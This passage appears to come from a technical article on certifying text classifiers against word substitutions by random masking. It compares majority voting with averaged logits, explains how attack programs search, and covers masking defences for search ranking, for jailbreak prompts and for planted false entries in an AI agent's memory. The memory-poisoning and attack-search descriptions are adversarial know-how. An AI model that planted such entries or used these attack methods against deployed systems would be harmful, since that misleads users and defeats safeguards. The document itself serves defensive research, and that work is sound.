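5. For each remaining rate, find the share of validation texts that the system both classifies correctly and certifies against d changed words. Use the valid test, without the correction factor. Choose the rate with the highest share.
6. Check the results separately for short and long texts, and for each class. If the best rate clearly varies with length, set the number of visible words by length.
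7. Fix the rule and measure its performance once on a separate test set.

The share in step 5 is a better guide than the median radius, because masking rates with the same median can still differ widely. In the replication on AGNEWS, the median is 4 at both 90% and 95% masking, but an operator can't tell from this which rate certifies more texts against three changed words, or against six. With 1,000 validation texts, a share of around 60% has a margin of error of about three points, so a small lead for one rate may be due to chance. In that case, the rate with better clean accuracy is the sensible choice.

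*AdaptDel* includes a similar search for deletion rates. It groups texts by length and, for each group, looks for the number of remaining words that gives the largest radius at which at least 75% of the texts can be certified, or 40% on Yelp. To save computation, it uses at most 200 texts per group and 256 copies per certificate. It also trains a single base classifier on deletion rates between 70% and 99%, and does not retrain it after the search. Huang and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to sampling noise. The chosen number of words did not always increase with text length, and the method did poorly on the shortest quarter of LUN.

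That search uses training texts, on which vote shares can be much too high, making heavy masking look safer than it is. On CIFAR-10 with 75 pixels visible, Levine and Feizi's base classifier was right on 99.3% of masked training images but only 74.1% of masked test images. It had memorized the training set even though the masks were new each time.

Suppose the operator of a spam filter wants to certify six changed words and will accept losing one point of accuracy. The published replication's results on Spam-assassin give a rough example of how to choose the masking rate. Masking 80% of the words can certify at most three changes, and masking 95% loses two points of accuracy. Masking 90% loses 0.4 points and gives a median radius of six words. But certifying six words at that rate requires about 97% of the votes, while masking 92% would require only 89%, so rates slightly above 90% are also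 worth testing.

No masking rate in the replication certifies half of the film reviews against three word substitutions while keeping the loss of accuracy within five points. At a rate of 80%, the median certified radius is one word, and at 90%, accuracy falls by 6.6 points. Someone running a review classifier would have to accept protection against fewer substitutions, fewer certified reviews or lower accuracy.

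## Combining the copies by majority vote or by averaged scores

The smoothed classifier described so far counts one vote per masked copy. For each copy, a model such as BERT computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version of RanMASK that averages the logits over all copies and returns the class with the highest average. Only the voting version has a guarantee, and in tests with attack programs the two versions' results can differ by more than 50 percentage points.

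### What the proof covers

The proof that Levine and Feizi gave for votes extends to averages if the scores have a fixed range. Let the base classifier give class c a score between 0 and 1 on each copy, and let s<sub>c</sub>(x) be the average over all possible copies of a text x. Copies that hide every changed word keep their scores. On the other copies, a share Δ of the total, each score can move by at most 1. Therefore

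|s<sub>c</sub>(x′) − s<sub>c</sub>(x)| ≤ Δ

A vote is the special case of averaging in which every score is 0 or 1. The scores can also be class probabilities, which classifiers usually compute from the logits with the softmax formula. Softmax makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to 1, so a class with an average probability above 1/2 must win, and the simple test for a certificate becomes s<sub>c</sub>(x) − Δ > 1/2.

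Logits have no fixed range, so when they are averaged, a few copies can outweigh all the others. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier scores the right class 2 points higher on 80% of the copies and the wrong class 10 points higher on the other 20%. The right class wins the majority vote, but its average lead is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so averaged logits give the wrong answer. Averaged probabilities give the right answer, because a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88% and a deficit of 10 points to almost zero, so the right class averages about 70%.

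An attacker could exploit this with a single word. In the 43-word news item with four words showing, a changed word is visible in 9.3% of the copies. If "sports" leads another topic by 4 points on every copy of the original, one replacement flips the averaged logits when the other topic leads by more than 39 points on the copies that show it. A gap that large would be unusual, but the proof has to allow for it. With two classes, a developer could restore a guarantee by capping the lead on each copy at 10 points in either direction. Certifying one changed word would then require an average lead of about 1.9 points.

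In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), one model's logits outweighed those of two others in this way. The paper combines three image classifiers, each trained by a different method to resist attacks. Under attack, the summed logits gave the right class for 51.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and a majority vote did so for 57.4%. On the images that the attack had altered to make the summed logits favour a wrong class, two of the models were still right about two-thirds of the time. The third was right on only 48.8%, and its logits had shifted the sum towards the wrong class.

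The vote's advantage depended on the models being different. With three models trained by the same method, summed logits kept 56.4% and the vote 54.9%, though the attacks were not quite the same. RanMASK runs all its copies through a single model, so it may not get the benefit that Devvrit and colleagues found.

### Certifying an average

An average needs a different allowance for sampling error, because the Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to counts. Hoeffding's inequality works for any scores between 0 and 1. With n copies and a permitted error of α, it gives

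lower bound = observed average − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

For 5,000 copies and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.017 from the average score. On the news item, an average of 0.86 has a lower bound of 0.843, and a vote share of 0.86 has a lower bound of 0.852. The certified radius is 4 in both cases. With 100 copies, the average has a lower bound of 0.738 and a radius of 2, while the vote share has a lower bound of 0.790 and a radius of 3. The difference is largest when the copies agree. If they are unanimous, 84 votes are enough to certify six changed words, while averaging with Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,200 copies even if every score is exactly 1.

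If we ignore sampling error, whether majority vote or averaged scores certifies more words depends on the base classifier's confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. The table gives three invented cases for the 43-word item, with two classes and exact averages.

| Probability of the right class on each copy | Vote share | Radius by vote | Average probability | Radius by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
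| 90% on every copy | 1.00 | 6 | 0.90 | 4 |
| 88% on four-fifths of copies, almost 0% on the rest | 0.80 | 3 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 95% on three-fifths of copies, 45% on the rest | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

Averaging does better only in the last case, where the wrong answers win by small margins. Voting does better when the base classifier is usually right but not completely sure, which is probably common when a copy shows only four words.

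Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained larger radii for averaged scores by using the whole distribution of scores instead of only its mean. They worked on images with Gaussian noise, but the idea also applies to masking. In the worst case, the attacker's words appear in the copies with the highest scores, and all those scores fall to 0. If the right class has a probability of 90% on every copy, the attacker can lower the average by at most 0.9Δ. For five changed words, this leaves 0.9 × (1 − 0.402) = 0.538, so the radius in the first row rises from 4 to 5. Multiplying Δ by 0.9 resembles RanMASK's correction factor, but it is valid here because no copy has a score above 0.9.

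Kumar and colleagues also point out that a vote counts a copy with 51% confidence the same as one with 99%. If every copy of the news item gave "sports" a probability of 55%, the vote would be unanimous and the radius would be 6, although the base classifier was almost undecided on each copy. With averaged probabilities, replacing even one word could change the result, since 0.55 × (1 − 0.093) is just under one half. A large certified radius therefore does not indicate that the label is likely to be correct. An operator who wants to guarantee a confidence level as well as a label has a good reason to average probabilities.

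### How the attack programs search

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK against three attack programs. TextFooler swaps words for others with similar meanings, BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the sentence, and DeepWordBug garbles characters within words.

All three attack programs submit texts to the classifier and read the class scores it returns, without access to its inner workings. They look for the position where a change would do the most damage, try several replacements there and keep the one that lowers the correct class's score the most. If no replacement lowers the score, they leave the word unchanged. They then move on to the next position and continue until the label changes or they run out of options.

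This search works well when the scores change gradually. Suppose three replacements together turn a "sports" item into "business", reducing the lead of "sports" from 6 points to 4, then 2, then −1. A program that receives the averaged logits can find the three replacements one at a time. If it receives only vote shares, and "sports" gets every vote until its lead disappears, the first two replacements appear to have no effect, so the program may never try the third together with them.

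### RanMASK's results under attack

The next table gives RanMASK's accuracy under attack on four datasets, as percentages. Each cell lists the undefended classifier first, then RanMASK with averaged logits, then RanMASK with a majority vote. The base model is RoBERTa, and each decision uses 100 copies. For SNLI, the classifier decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

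| Dataset, masking rate | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS, 90% | 15.8 / 42.7 / 55.1 | 26.7 / 30.0 / 41.1 | 33.0 / 45.4 / 57.5 |
| SST2, 30% | 5.4 / 8.9 / 12.9 | 6.2 / 9.5 / 11.4 | 17.0 / 21.1 / 27.5 |
| IMDB, 30% | 0.5 / 23.5 / 18.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 / 17.0 | 48.5 / 62.0 / 66.0 |
| SNLI, 15% | 3.9 / 10.8 / 21.5 | 0.6 / 1.2 / 5.8 | 4.2 / 6.8 / 23.0 |

On AGNEWS, RanMASK does better than the undefended classifier under either rule, and majority voting beats averaging the logits by 11 or 12 points. On SST2 the gains are small, though masking guided by a language model raised the voting result under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%.

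The choice of rule also affects which defence looks best. Zeng and colleagues compared RanMASK with a classifier also trained on deliberately altered texts, which kept 23.7%, 39.1% and 49.7% on AGNEWS under the three attacks. With a majority vote, RanMASK beats this classifier under all three attacks on both AGNEWS and SNLI. With averaged logits, it does so only under TextFooler on AGNEWS and under none of the attacks on SNLI.

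On IMDB, averaging logits does better than voting under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, although the results table's caption says voting is best under all three attacks. The advantage is about five points and may be due to chance. Every IMDB percentage is a multiple of one half, which suggests a test on 200 reviews instead of the 1,000 stated in the paper. With 200 reviews, a lead of 5.5 points would be 11 reviews.

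These results are consistent with RanMASK's certificates, because the attack programs may change far more words than the certificates cover. An AGNEWS text with a certified radius of 4 can be misclassified after an attack changes ten words. On the other three datasets, the masking rate is too low to certify even one changed word, so any protection shown in the table for those datasets is not guaranteed.

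On AGNEWS, RanMASK's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 30.4% on texts of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% on texts of more than 50. On SST2, it changed little with length. Zeng and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of revealing words, which grows with length in news items but not in film reviews.

### Why 5% masking looks so strong

Some of the highest scores in the paper come from a version of RanMASK that masks almost no words. Zeng and colleagues also ran tests on AGNEWS with BERT as the base model and included SAFER, Ye and colleagues' method, which replaces words with synonyms instead of masking them. In each cell, the first figure is for averaged logits and the second is for a majority vote.

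| System | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.6 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| SAFER | 26.1 / 78.6 | 29.0 / 63.4 | 31.9 / 78.4 |
| RanMASK, 5% masking | 13.2 / 68.6 | 25.6 / 63.0 | 23.4 / 77.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% masking | 47.3 / 51.9 | 38.3 / 46.3 | 39.6 / 51.8 |

At 5% masking, the system hides two words of an average news item. A changed word is visible in about 95% of the copies, so the proof certifies nothing. Yet under TextFooler, this version appears to be 17 points better than RanMASK with 90% masking when both use a majority vote, but it is 34 points worse when both average their logits.

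The copies are nearly complete at 5% masking, so the base classifier gives almost all of them the same label. The vote stays close to unanimous while the attacker's replacements gradually weaken the correct class, so the attack program can't detect its progress. Averaging the logits reveals this progress, and accuracy falls to 13.2%, not far above the undefended classifier's. The version with 90% masking loses only 4.6 points under the same change, so most of its resistance to TextFooler doesn't come from hiding the scores.

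Zeng and colleagues used entropy to measure how close to unanimous the predictions were on 1,000 AGNEWS texts before TextFooler made any changes. Entropy is 0 when every vote goes to one class and increases as the votes spread out. The average was 0.006 for SAFER. For RanMASK it was 0.025 at 5% masking, 0.036 at 10%, 0.102 at 50% and 0.587 at 90%. If these figures use natural logarithms, a text with one dissenting vote in 100 has an entropy of 0.056, so most texts at 5% masking must have had no dissenting votes. The average at 90% masking is close to 0.56, the entropy of a text with 86% of the votes for one topic and the rest spread evenly over the other three.

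With voting, accuracy under attack follows a U-shaped curve as the masking rate rises, dropping steeply between 5% and 30% and then climbing until 90%. With averaged logits, accuracy has no early peak and generally rises with the masking rate, jumping between 70% and 90%. The U-shape probably arises because voting with light masking hides the scores from the attacker even though few of the attacker's words are removed, while at intermediate rates the attacker can start to track progress through the votes before masking offers much protection.

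A developer who tested only the voting version could easily choose the wrong masking rate. In the TextFooler tests, 5% masking had higher clean accuracy than 90% masking (93.9% compared with 90.3%) and higher accuracy under attack. The developer could not tell from those two measures that 5% masking gave almost no real protection and no guarantee.

SAFER's lead over RanMASK under TextFooler is also hard to interpret, because SAFER used the same synonym table as the attack program. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that SAFER with averaged logits had 46.6% accuracy under TextFooler when it shared the attacker's table and 31.8% when it used a different one.

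### Other tests of the same effect

The benchmark by Li and colleagues also compares the two rules. Under the TextFooler attack, RanMASK with 5% masking kept 68.6% accuracy with majority voting and 21.5% with averaged logits. With 90% masking, it kept 47.9% and 37.9%. These results are hardly independent evidence, since three of RanMASK's four authors also worked on the benchmark, and some of the benchmark's figures are identical to those in the RanMASK paper.

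Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*. Their system, RSMI, adds noise inside the language model and masks the words that most influence its answer. They averaged logits in their main tests because voting hides the scores that the attack programs need. When they repeated the attacks with voting in an appendix, accuracy under TextFooler rose by 8.5 to 22.4 points across three datasets and two base models. On AGNEWS with BERT, for example, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 85.4%.

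Moon and colleagues also found that randomness can hinder an attack even without voting. They trained a model on randomly masked texts, hid one random word per copy and varied the number of copies per decision. The attack succeeded on 86.65% of texts with one copy, 97.95% with five and 100% with 50. With a single copy, the score depends partly on which word the system hides, so a replacement can look effective only because of that choice. Averaging over more copies reduces this noise and makes the attack easier. The attack was also more successful with 50 copies than with one at every setting from two to five masked words per copy.

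More copies make a certificate more precise, so if a system seems safer with fewer copies, noise is probably the reason. Anyone testing a smoothed classifier should repeat the attack with several times as many copies. If accuracy drops a lot, the first result was too optimistic.

Huang and colleagues, who are independent of the RanMASK team, attacked RanMASK at 90% masking on five datasets. Their attack programs received the smoothed classifier's confidence, which is its share of votes. The first figure in each cell is for an undefended RoBERTa classifier and the second for RanMASK.

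| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS | 22.1 / 48.5 | 29.0 / 45.1 | 43.5 / 47.7 |
| IMDB | 8.0 / 53.0 | 9.2 / 52.4 | 30.0 / 45.9 |
| Spam-assassin | 36.2 / 93.9 | 54.6 / 93.5 | 80.2 / 92.1 |
| LUN | 64.6 / 90.5 | 57.2 / 88.8 | 78.5 / 90.5 |
| SatNews | 50.7 / 80.7 | 51.3 / 74.5 | 61.4 / 80.8 |

The attacks lowered accuracy on the spam data by only three to five points, which is impressive. On AGNEWS, RanMASK scored five to ten points lower than Zeng and colleagues' results under TextFooler and DeepWordBug, and it beat the undefended classifier by just four points under DeepWordBug. The method that deletes words instead of masking them scored one to nine points higher than RanMASK in all 15 comparisons.

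A time limit may have raised some of these figures. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. RanMASK needs 100 model calls to answer one query, and its copies are as long as the original text, so an attack on a long text can run out of time before it has tried all its options. This may partly explain why RanMASK kept 53.0% on IMDB here but only 18.0% in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, though those tests used 30% masking.

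The time limit most clearly affects the results for Clare, an attack program that also inserts words. Every Clare attack on SatNews ran out of time against both smoothed classifiers, so their accuracy under attack equals their clean accuracy. On AGNEWS, Clare made an average of 4,253 queries to RanMASK and 8,891 to the faster deletion system. RanMASK's higher accuracy there, 77.3% compared with 67.9%, may be due only to its slower responses. An attacker with more computing power or time would not face the same limit.

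Huang and colleagues also took texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier and gave them to RanMASK. It correctly labelled 90.8% of TextFooler's altered texts on AGNEWS and 77.3% on IMDB. These results can't be due to hidden scores or time limits, because TextFooler never queried RanMASK. But the test only covers attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

### Attackers who do not need the scores

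Zeng and colleagues argue that voting forces an attacker to use programs that work from the final label alone. Such a program can start with a text so heavily altered that the classifier gets it wrong, then restore the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. It needs no score showing whether a change nearly worked. The lack of effective attacks on voting systems, which Li and colleagues reported in 2021, is a poor reason to trust voting as a defence.

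The attacker in the proof doesn't have this problem, because the proof allows them to know everything about the system. Anyone with a copy of the base classifier can mask a text, compute the logits and use them to guide the search, even if the deployed system reveals only a label. Someone without a copy could train a similar model and hope that the same replacements work on both.

Devvrit and colleagues tested this kind of attack on their image classifiers. The obvious approach is to attack the summed logits in the hope of changing the vote too, which is how Tramèr and colleagues had broken an earlier voting defence. Against the vote of three different models, a strong attack on the summed logits left an accuracy of 65.2%. Devvrit and colleagues then designed an attack for voting. At each step, it targets the least confident of the models that still give the right answer, because that model's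 vote should be the easiest to change. This lowered accuracy to 57.3%. RayS, which uses only the final label, lowered it to 62.6%.

Testing with an attack designed for scores had therefore overstated the voting system's accuracy by about eight points. A similar attack aimed at RanMASK's votes would search for replacements that affect the copies where the right class leads by the least, and ignore copies that are already misclassified. It would find weaknesses that neither the vote share nor the averaged logits show directly.

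### Which rule to use

Zeng and colleagues recommend voting in deployed systems and averaging logits when researchers compare defences, and Li and colleagues give the same advice. The advice is sensible, but both parts need some qualification.

For certification, a majority vote is usually the best choice. It has a valid proof, the Clopper–Pearson bound uses the copies efficiently, and the radius does not shrink when the base classifier is right but unsure. Averaged probabilities are a valid alternative, and the operator can compare the two on validation texts before choosing one. Averaged logits can be certified only if the developer caps them.

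A deployed system should use the same rule as its certificate, because a certificate for the vote does not cover predictions from averaged logits. This is a stronger argument for voting than the difficulty it causes attack programs, since an operator can cause the same difficulty with any rule by returning only the label and keeping the scores private. Hiding the scores is still worthwhile because many attackers will use standard programs, but it is not part of the guarantee.

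If researchers replace the vote with averaged logits during testing, they remove the hiding effect but also test a different classifier from the one with the certificate. An attack may change the label chosen by the averaged logits without changing the majority label, or the reverse. It would be better to keep the vote as the final decision and let the attack program use the averaged logits or probabilities to guide its search. The attack then succeeds only if the majority label changes.

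Each text that appears to fool the classifier should also be classified again with several thousand fresh copies, to separate real failures from unlucky samples. Suppose there are two possible labels and the right one has a true vote share of 55% on an altered text. About 13% of samples of 100 copies will still give the wrong label a majority. An attack program that makes 30 such queries is almost certain to get the wrong label at least once, at which point it stops and reports success. When Moon and colleagues reran RSMI on texts that had fooled it, it labelled most of them correctly.

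The same kind of test can check the certification program. The tester limits the attack to each text's certified radius and gives it access to the scores and plenty of time. At 95% confidence, a few certificates may be wrong by chance, but attacks that still succeed after a recount should be very rare. If more than a handful do, the program probably has an error or uses RanMASK's correction factor.

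## Applying random masking to language models, search ranking and stored memory

The counting argument works for any input made of separate units, as long as the attacker can change only a few units and the system bases its answer on a random selection of them. Researchers have therefore tried it on systems other than ordinary text classifiers.

| Use | What the system hides | One changed unit | What the guarantee concerns |
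|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as classifier | words of the text | one word | the label |
| Search ranking | words of each document | one word of a document | which documents can reach the top results |
| Memory of an AI agent | stored entries | one planted entry | the chance of a false answer |
| Text with an image | tokens (the image receives noise instead) | one token, plus a limited change to the image | the label "unsafe" |

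### Language models without retraining

Zeng and colleagues trained their base classifier on masked texts, which is expensive for a large language model and impossible for someone who can only send it prompts. Without such training, masking lowers accuracy, even at rates much lower than certification needs. Alpaca, an instruction-following language model from 2023, correctly labelled 89% of complete SST2 film-review sentences, but only 84% with 5% masking, which hides about one word per sentence. On AGNEWS, accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

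Zhang and colleagues therefore prompt the model to replace every mask with a suitable word before it classifies each copy, a step they call self-denoising. When most of the words are hidden, so little context remains that the model may write a sentence with a different meaning, so the system deletes the masks and classifies the remaining words. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to harmful requests in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. In their certification experiments, they filled in the masks at masking rates up to 60% and deleted them at rates of 70% and above. With 5% masking, self-denoising raised Alpaca's accuracy to 90% on SST2 and 84% on AGNEWS.

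### Why a repair step keeps the guarantee

Suppose an attacker changes "like" to "hate" in "I really like the movie", and the system masks every word except the first, fourth and fifth. Both versions become "I [MASK] [MASK] the movie". The model might complete this as "I absolutely loved the movie", but it completes both versions the same way, so they get the same label.

The repair step and the classifier together form a base classifier that receives a masked copy and returns a label. The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to the combination. Repair changes only the vote share, ideally raising it. The overlap probability Δ stays the same because repair doesn't affect which positions are visible.

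Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same masked copy may get a different label each time. The argument still works if we replace the vote on each copy with the probability that repair and classification yield a given class. Identical copies have identical probabilities, so the bound for averaged scores applies. The Clopper–Pearson bound is also still valid if the system draws a new mask and makes new random choices for every vote.

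But the repair step must not receive any information about the hidden words. Its instructions can include worked examples, but only if these are the same for every text. If the system picked examples that resemble the original text, an attacker could influence the repair even of a copy in which every changed word is hidden.

### What self-denoising gains

Ji and colleagues certified 100 texts from each dataset, using 500 copies per text. With up to 5% of the words substituted, they report that self-denoising improved on RanMASK's certified accuracy by 11.5% on SST2 and 26.3% on AGNEWS. These gains are probably relative, like the paper's other improvements. The certified accuracies are unreliable because both systems use RanMASK's correction factor.

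Stating the budget as a percentage also makes some of the results look stronger than they are. A typical SST2 sentence has 19 words, so a 4% budget is less than one word. For budgets of 1% to 4%, the best masking rate for RanMASK on SST2 was 10%, which is too low to certify anything. At 5%, the best rate jumped to 80%. On AGNEWS it jumped from 20% to 70% between budgets of 2% and 3%, where the budget for a 43-word item first reaches a whole word. The certified accuracies at budgets below these jumps therefore mostly measure ordinary accuracy. Ji and colleagues chose a separate masking rate for each budget, so no single classifier achieves all the results on their curves.

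They also attacked 200 texts per dataset with DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which makes both character and word changes. The table shows accuracy under attack, with a masking rate of 5% for the systems that use masking.

| System | SST2, DeepWordBug | SST2, TextBugger | AGNEWS, DeepWordBug | AGNEWS, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 52.0% | 45.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| RanMASK | 52.5% | 48.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
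| Self-denoising | 64.5% | 55.5% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

The improvement over RanMASK is large, but none of it is certified. Some of it may come from the votes being more unanimous, which hides the scores from the attack programs.

Filling in the masks doubles the number of model calls, because the model has to fill in each copy and then classify it. More recent models probably handle incomplete text much better than Alpaca, so they may gain less from this step. They could reach larger certified radii through higher vote shares, but the maximum radius at each masking rate would be the same.

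### Filling gaps with synonyms of the hidden words

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, fill the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, without calling a language model. The synonyms come mainly from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They report that their method was about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising.

But a synonym reveals information about the hidden word it replaces. Suppose a sentence calls an airline's response "thoughtful", and an attacker changes the word to "dreadful". When the system hides that word, it might write "considerate" in a copy of the original and "awful" in a copy of the altered text. The published proof assumes that two copies are the same whenever their visible original words are the same, which is false here. An attacker can influence even the copies that hide every changed word, so the guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary substitutions.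 A guarantee against swaps from a fixed synonym table might be provable, but it would need a different argument.

Two other steps cause similar problems. Before masking, a language model selects the most important words and discards the rest. The certified radius applies to this shortened text, but changing one word of the full text could change which words are selected, and so change several words of the shortened text. After filling the gaps, the system discards copies whose meaning differs too much from the unmasked input, so an attacker who changes the input can affect which copies count. A safe alternative to discarding copies would be to let the base classifier answer "unclear" based on a single masked copy.

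With GPT-3.5 as the base model, Wang and colleagues report an average certified radius of 3.51 words on AGNEWS, compared with 3.08 for self-denoising and 2.78 for RanMASK. They ran all three systems on the shortened texts and set the correction factor to the vote share, so none of these figures is a valid guarantee for the full text.

### From a label to a ranking

Search engines often find candidate documents with a fast method and then rank them with a slower model. *RobustMask* defends this second step against an attacker who edits a low-ranked document to move it into the top results, such as the top ten. It masks words in copies of each document and averages the copies' relevance scores, which lie between 0 and 1.

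The bound for averaged scores then gives a guarantee about order. Changing d words can raise a document's average score by at most Δ, so a lower-ranked document cannot overtake the tenth if

score of the tenth document − score of the lower document > Δ

If the attacker can also edit the tenth document, the gap must exceed the sum of the two documents' Δs. When only the lower document changes, the test can succeed even if Δ is above one half, because the gap can be as large as 1.

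*RobustMask* applies the test only to the eleventh document. This is enough if all documents outside the top ten have the same Δ, since the eleventh has the highest score among them. But Δ depends on a document's length, so a full check would test each candidate separately or use the largest Δ.

For a 58-word passage with six words visible, Δ is 0.103 for one changed word, 0.198 for two and 0.284 for three. A gap of 0.25 therefore protects against two changes. Neighbouring documents in a ranking are often about equally relevant, so many gaps will be smaller than 0.25.

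The paper's main claim is that it can certify more than 20% of the top-ten documents against changes to up to 30% of the content. For the 58-word passage, 30% is about 17 words, and Δ is then 0.889. A valid certificate at this masking rate would require the tenth document to score near 1 and the eleventh near 0. This seems unlikely to happen often, and the errors in the published theorem probably explain the claim. The printed procedure also does not account for sampling error.

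Masking does little harm to ordinary search quality. On MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and passages, masking 60% of the words lowered the ranking score from 34.3 to 34.1. This score is higher when the first relevant passage appears nearer the top.

They also attacked the rankings for the TREC 2019 queries, a smaller collection with expert relevance judgments. Stuffing a document with words from the query moved it into the top ten in 92.9% of attempts against an undefended BERT ranker. Masking 30% of the words reduced this to 64.3%, masking 60% reduced it to 33.3%, and masking 90% reduced it to 11.9%. The success rate of PRADA, a program that substitutes words, fell from 78.6% to 23.8% at 90% masking. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 42 attempts per attack.

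No attack succeeded against BGE, another widely used ranking model, at 90% masking. But the paper doesn't report BGE's search quality at that rate, and a model that could no longer distinguish between the documents might also resist every attack.

The guarantee does not cover most of these tests. The keyword-stuffing test inserts a phrase at the start of the document and cuts the same number of words from the end. The paper treats this as word replacement, but the insertion shifts the rest of the text, so the word at nearly every position changes.

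### Planted entries in an agent's memory

An AI agent can store notes from past conversations and retrieve the relevant ones when someone asks a question. A user could get the agent to store a false company policy, which it would then repeat to other users. *SMSR* addresses this by having the agent answer from random selections of the retrieved notes.

The attacker knows how retrieval works and can plant up to t entries through ordinary use, but cannot alter or delete existing entries. A separate safeguard attaches a cryptographic signature to every entry the agent writes, and retrieval ignores unsigned entries. This stops someone who writes directly to the database, but not a user whose planted entries the agent has signed.

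For each question, the system retrieves the 20 most relevant entries and makes five random selections of five entries each. The agent answers from each selection. Another language model judges each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common verdict.

The counting argument carries over with entries in place of words. A planted entry pushes another one out of the top 20, so the list keeps its length and one item changes. A selection contains no planted entry with probability C(20 − t, 5) / C(20, 5), which is 75% when t is 1. If we assume that selections without planted entries never produce the malicious answer, a malicious majority requires at least three of the five selections to contain one:

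10 × 0.25<sup>3</sup> × 0.75<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.25<sup>4</sup> × 0.75 + 0.25<sup>5</sup> ≈ 10.4%

This limits the probability that the agent gives a malicious answer on one occasion, which a certified radius does not do. The limit rises to 40.2% with two planted entries and 68.4% with three. More selections reduce it only if fewer than half of them are expected to contain a planted entry. With three planted entries, about 60% do, so more selections would raise the limit. Retrieving more entries would lower it, but keeping it below 10% requires retrieving 39 entries if two are planted and 57 if three are.

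The proof also assumes that a verdict needs a majority to win, but the system returns the most common of three verdicts. With five selections, "malicious" can at best tie for first place with two votes, so the 10.4% limit holds if ties never go to the malicious answer. With seven, it can win with three votes against two and two, so the worst case for the system as described is 24.4%, not the 7.1% limit the paper gives. Declining to answer when no verdict has a majority would solve this.

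With the defence in place, one planted entry made Claude Haiku 4.5 give the malicious answer in 8.0% of 450 trials, which covered 15 questions about an invented company's policies. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also 8.0%. In a smaller test without a defence, a planted entry succeeded for 14 of the 15 questions. The measured rate is close to the limit because the agent usually repeated the false policy when it saw the planted entry.

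A smaller memory gives much weaker protection. With ten legitimate entries and one planted entry, the limit was 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%. In another test, the attacker planted the false policy by talking to the agent, and the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. The full defence lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85% and required ten model calls per question instead of one.

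An operator also has to keep t small. The paper suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, but an attacker could get around the limit by using several accounts and might get around the duplicate check by varying the wording.

### Text combined with images

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* covers an attacker who changes tokens and slightly alters an image. The application is a safety filter for captions and pictures that are harmless separately but hurtful together. Certifying the text and the image separately is not enough, because each certificate assumes that the other input stays the same.

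If the system masks the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image, the joint bound takes a simple form. Let p be the vote share, σ the noise level and ε the size of the image change, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After the attack, the vote share is at least

(1 − Δ) × Φ( Φ<sup>−1</sup>( (p − Δ) / (1 − Δ) ) − ε/σ )

Suppose p is 0.95 and the system masks each token with 90% probability. The text certificate then covers up to five changed tokens, and the image certificate covers a change of just under 1.645σ. But if an attacker changes both the text and the image up to these limits, the guaranteed vote share falls to about 23%.

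The experiments replaced tokens at random instead of masking them. They used LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe, and memes in which only the combination is unsafe. With 25% of the tokens replaced, the joint method could certify predictions against an average of 3.07 tokens added to the end of the text, but only 0.33 tokens changed anywhere in the text. The authors explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe caption safe.

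These figures also depend on an unusually low threshold. The filter answers "unsafe" if the probability of that label exceeds 0.0046%, rather than 50%. This makes "unsafe" answers much easier to certify but could cause many false alarms. The main test set contains only unsafe examples, so it cannot measure the false alarm rate.

Heavy masking works poorly for this task. When the researchers kept a random half of the words and image patches, the average vote share for "unsafe" fell from 100% to 12%, and they could certify none of 100 examples. When they kept 5%, the average share was 1.8%, below the 5% of votes that a single changed unit could affect. The evidence is a particular combination of words and image details, so hiding either part usually destroys it.

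### Open-ended answers

A vote only works if different copies can receive the same answer. This is easy with labels, but a language model may express the same idea in many ways. In a test of *SMSR* on 15 questions, the malicious answer won 93.3% of the time when votes were counted by identical wording, but 13.3% when a judge grouped the same answers by verdict. The planted claim tended to come back in the same words, while the other answers varied in wording, which split the vote among them.

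Some tasks have short answers that a program can compare directly. Wang and colleagues ran tests on school mathematics problems, where each answer is a number. But a guarantee against arbitrary substitutions is of little use for these problems, since changing "three apples" to "seven apples" should change the answer.

A judge can turn each longer answer into a label. If the judge's only input is the answer, labeling is another processing step after masking, so the guarantee covers the label. It doesn't cover the wording of the answer that the system returns, which an attacker may still influence. *SMSR*'s judge presumably needs access to the company's real policies to recognize a false one, and if it has that access, the system could discard every answer labeled malicious. It would be more realistic to group answers that make the same claim, without deciding which claim is true.

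Ji and colleagues used a judge to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model trained not to give them. Their system makes ten masked copies of the prompt, repairs and answers each one, and has the judge classify each answer as harmful or harmless. It then returns a random answer from the larger group.

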